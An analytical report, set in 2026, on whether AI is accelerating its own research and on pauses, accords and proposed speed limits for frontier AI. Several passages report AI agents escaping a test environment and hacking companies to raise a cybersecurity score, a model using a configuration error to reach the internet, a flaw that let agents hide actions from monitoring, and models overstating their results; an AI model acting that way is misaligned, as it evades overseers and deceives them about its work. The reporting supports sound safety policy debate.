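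METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust such estimates because it had found that programmers judged their own speed unreliably. METR (2026) describes an experiment in early 2025 in which programmers took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, programmers from the same group took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less. The true gain may have been larger, because the later study missed some of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

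A similar dispute arose over an earlier figure, Anthropic's suggestion in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. If the later estimate of 12 is correct and measures the same thing, it agrees with Cotra's calculation that researchers would need to be about ten times as fast. But the polls asked people to vote with emoji, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

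Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. If people spent no time on that 26% and did the rest at their old speed, they would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, or from causes other than AI.

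### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI development, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

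A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two accounts can both be true. AI could be contributing even if the trend is steady, because progress might have slowed without it as ideas became harder to find. Google may also have begun to benefit more between October and November, when it released several Gemini 4 models in quick succession. But the October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it contains measurements, while Kavukcuoglu's account comes from an interview. Google's experience makes it risky to assume that METR's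 estimate for Anthropic applies to the whole industry.

### What AI can't yet do alone

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a method the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models already knew of the method but still did not fully solve the task.

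*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test of AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These results are consistent with a large speed-up at Anthropic. An AI that writes and runs experiments well can save researchers a lot of time even if it chooses poor experiments when it works alone. Bot Mutiny reports METR's assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff saw "signs of life". The tests are also small (Epoch's covered a single method), and companies have stronger models that outsiders can't test.

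Better models are also making such tests less informative. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident that its speed-up was below twofold because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

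### Will chips limit the loop?

Some economists expect a shortage of computing power to stop the loop from running away. AI can multiply the number of researchers, in effect, but all of them need chips for their experiments. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If *L* is labour and *C* is computing power, and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

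*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 0.5 this gives the same result as the ten-week project, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes the square-root formula that Cotra uses. The table shows how much research output grows if the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
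| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

If σ is below 1, AI labour can raise output only up to a fixed limit until the company gets more chips, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra labour doubled progress, the strongest bottleneck views, such as the one in the first row, must be wrong. By Cotra's reasoning, research itself would have had to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which exceeds the limit in the second row too. Both arguments depend on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

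A bottleneck could still appear later. When AI was less helpful, there may have been many ways to save chips through better programming, but these will run out. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at a larger scale, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

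Even without a compute bottleneck, the feedback loop might not keep accelerating progress. Better models have to add research labour, which has to produce more research, which has to produce better models. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done improves AI enough to make research 2^*p* times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the last. If *p* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *p* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows unless new chips offset the effect.

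Nobody knows whether *p* is above 1. Davidson now thinks better models add much more labour than he had believed, and that extra labour adds somewhat more research. He also thinks a given amount of research now produces slightly more AI progress, as the success of reinforcement learning suggests. He still says *p* could be above or below 1. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects it to become two to three times as fast once AI does all the research.

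### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used for the 18-month takeoff period, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

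Their main evidence is METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI accounts for much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guesses, the forecast loses much of its support. Cotra relies on the same METR assessment when she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson has also read the assessment, but is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating.

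Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on who leads its research, in which Claude leads the work by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The share of research Claude leads has risen very quickly from almost nothing, but the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. In August 2026, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI also predicted recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Both work for companies that would benefit if investors believed them.

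### Does the loop favour the leader?

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and help from AI doubles each company's progress from 14 to 28 index points a year once that company reaches a certain level of ability. The follower reaches that level three months after the leader and stays three months behind. But the gap in ability doubles, because three months of progress is now 7 points instead of 3.5. If the follower never gets the same help, it is 17.5 points behind a year after the leader speeds up, which is 15 months of progress at its old pace.

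The leader can strengthen this advantage by keeping its best model private, so that its researchers have a better assistant than rivals can buy. The leader may also earn more, and Todd notes that revenue pays for more computing power. If computing power is the bottleneck, the loop will favour whichever company has the most chips, even if another has the better model.

Followers benefit from AI too. They can rent a leader's released models to write their code. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering and poor at original research, which helps a company reproducing a known method more than one that needs a new idea. So far the leaders have also stayed close together. In October 2026, Google reported no significant speed-up from AI. That same month, its Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new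 #1*, 2026).

The expectation of a decisive lead is probably already adding to the pressure to race. 鲍 reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending. Sekhon admitted that current AI revenue doesn't justify that spending and that the technology is still far from redesigning itself. Companies are therefore spending partly to get an early start on recursive self-improvement, which may never become as strong as they hope.

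A large lead could eventually weaken the pressure. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' model of a patent race, a follower that falls clearly behind drops out and the leader slows down. In AI, the follower might keep racing because it expects the leader to hit a bottleneck or counts on copying the leader's methods. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was before slowing down. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, but rivals keep their best models and most useful research data private for the same reason Anthropic does.

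## What happens to the pace when one developer slows down?

If fear of rivals sets the pace of AI development, no company should be able to slow down alone for long. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic reportedly delayed a training run by six weeks. These slowdowns are only a weak test of the idea, because they were short and each covered only some of a company's work.

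### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They had then hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI confirmed a wider slowdown ten days later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

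OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some of this work had resumed by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI studied smaller ones. Sam Altman said the pause would delay later models but not the next release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, in the same week as new models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

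The safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause itself did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored AI activity uses. If that applied to an entire training run, the run would need 20% more chips, a delay of about six weeks at the current fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The true delay is probably shorter, because not all of a run's computing power goes to activity that needs monitoring.

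The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it OpenAI's second in three months. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a month after it stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models that September.

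### Too short to see

Anthropic's six-week delay is reportedly one of several voluntary steps that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Any effect on released models would probably appear in 2027.

The table compares the three slowdowns with the usual rise in the record on Epoch AI's capability index, which is 14 points a year.

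| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Usual rise in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Less than a month | Less than 1.2 points |
| Anthropic, reported in November | One training run | 6 weeks | 1.6 points |

The index can't detect changes this small. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extended about three points either side of the estimate, so even if all frontier development stopped for two months, the resulting gap could be smaller than the error in a single score. A pause by one company would have less effect, because it slows the frontier only if that company would otherwise have set the next record.

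Progress did not visibly slow in the months after OpenAI's pauses. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was far above any earlier model's, and in October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. But companies had probably done much of the work on these models before the pauses, and Google hadn't paused. The releases show that rivals kept going, but they can't show whether any rival sped up or slowed down because of the pauses.

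OpenAI may also have had reasons other than safety, though outsiders have no good way to tell. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a lull across the leading laboratories that August, which cynics blamed on high spending or a shortage of chips. A shortage is plausible, because by September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that talk of safety could hide a disappointing training run.

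OpenAI paused at a bad time for its business. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some investors were unhappy about its slower growth. The pause counts against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping at all. It is easier to reconcile with the weaker claim that competition makes stopping difficult, because OpenAI stopped after failures of its own security, when carrying on could have led to another attack in its name, and restarted within weeks. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer hold back for six months while its rivals continued.

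### Asking for a limit on everyone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that urges the American government to support an international system able to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording.

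The statement is good evidence of what the signatories believe. They see decisions that outsiders can't, and a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. But that belief also gives their employers an excuse not to act alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, rejected that excuse in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

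In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, an effect METR later estimated for Anthropic. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

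Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm it, and thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
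2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step needs government help because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back their products.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models within hours of each other.

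Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that these were cheaper models, not a major step up in ability. Releasing them therefore didn't break a promise to slow frontier development, but it shows that public agreement about safety did not reduce competition for customers. An economist quoted by Nolan said the two companies' price war was reducing their ability to profit from AI, which could leave them less money for research.

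Both companies' leaders also believe that competition speeds up AI. In November, Amodei wrote that being ahead makes a company better at spreading good safety practices but "also accelerates the field". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that competition drives progress but argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. None of the three estimates the size of the effect.

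### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering making it binding.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that some of the audits are independent and that the companies promised to protect against AI getting into systems it should not reach. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Amodei says the accord recommends something similar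 to his embedded evaluators.

The accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that passes every audit may still train the largest model it can afford. An audit could delay a model by finding a fault, but because the accord is voluntary, the company would decide how long to wait. On the same occasion, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres, which would speed up development.

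The accord could still weaken one motive for racing. A company that believes its rivals are skipping safety work has a reason to skip some too, and honest audits would make that belief less likely. The audits would not ease the company's fear that a careful rival is ahead.

### Would China stop?

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common objection to slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

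How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, or about 4.7 points at the usual rate of 14 a year. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would disappear in eight months. It might last longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy, and because American companies' unreleased models add to the lead. But on these figures, Bessent is right that a long slowdown by one country would be risky for anyone who thinks the lead matters.

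His objection has less force against an agreement that includes China. Amodei wants to pursue one while keeping American restrictions on chip exports, which would protect the lead in the meantime. He also welcomed a hotline the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit training, but the two governments could use it to discuss a limit.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether racing would serve either country. It describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' model.

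They reply that this case leaves out most of the danger, because a country that races alone can lose control of its own AI or provoke a preventive war. If that danger is great enough, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for companies.

Restraint is still fragile, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and argue that a country's own choices affect what its opponent does. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, so losing would be less terrible than Bessent suggests. The argument therefore depends on what each government believes about the danger and the other side. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop for a while when its own AI frightens it, but a government that has had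 no such scare may not.

### Who gains and who loses from delay?

Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so its chief executive should not decide how fast everyone goes. Others suspect that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out. Some proposals could have that effect, because rich companies can more easily afford permanent evaluators and extensive audits.

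A limit on speed at the frontier would make the leading companies wait while those behind caught up, as in the example of the United States and China. The leaders could gain only if the limit also held back their followers or saved the leaders money they would otherwise spend on racing. Whether a limit protects incumbents therefore depends on its details, which is a good reason not to let incumbents write the rules. The politician Alex Bores has pointed out that OpenAI, while calling for restraint, worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several American states.

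If AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Investors would lose money too. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe at the start would wipe them all out. Delaying it by a year would give up at most a fiftieth of the benefits, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Counting the lives lost in a catastrophe would lower that threshold. Someone who thinks a year would make almost no difference to safety should reject the delay, and so might someone with a fatal illness.

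The dispute is therefore largely about what researchers could do with the time. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Amodei thinks this was right in 2023, when studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models available was, he says, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to learn from them before anyone builds the next generation. This seems a good answer for a delay of a year or two, but it would weaken over a longer one as researchers ran out of things to learn from the same models.

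### A limit that rivals could trust

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Under such a law, a company would have less to fear from its rivals' hidden progress, provided the law covered the places where they could hide it.

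A limit on AI development has to apply to models from the time they are trained, not just when they are released, because a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. It also has to cover more than pre-training, the first large training run, because many recent gains came from reinforcement learning and experiments. OpenAI's August pause stopped reinforcement learning, which a rule about pre-training alone would not have covered. The limit would also have to restrict how much research AI does for the company, because that research can raise the pace even if the company adds no chips.

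Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and their owners know who rents them. But developers can get around a cap on chips with better algorithms, so evaluators would also need to test the models. Evaluators who relied on scores alone would be slow to catch cheating. If the limit were 7 index points a year and one company secretly kept gaining 14, it would take nearly six months to get 3.25 points ahead, which is about the margin of error of a single score on the public index. Evaluators inside the company could catch it sooner by reading its training records and running more tests.

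Evaluators would also have to report quickly, since restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model can break down when firms learn of a rival's progress too late. They would need to tell rivals whether a company was within the limit without revealing its methods. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how hard that is. A law could require a public pass-or-fail result and leave the evidence with a regulator.

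Embedded evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its main safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the two organisations had not verified this. A binding limit would need someone with the right to go back and check, and a penalty that outweighs the lead a developer would gain by breaking it.

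The limit would also have to cover every developer close enough to the frontier to take the lead. A rule covering only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave them worrying about Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, and an American law couldn't bind a Chinese company. If the others were far enough behind, the three could slow down for some months before that worry became serious, but a four-month lead would give them little time to persuade anyone else to join.
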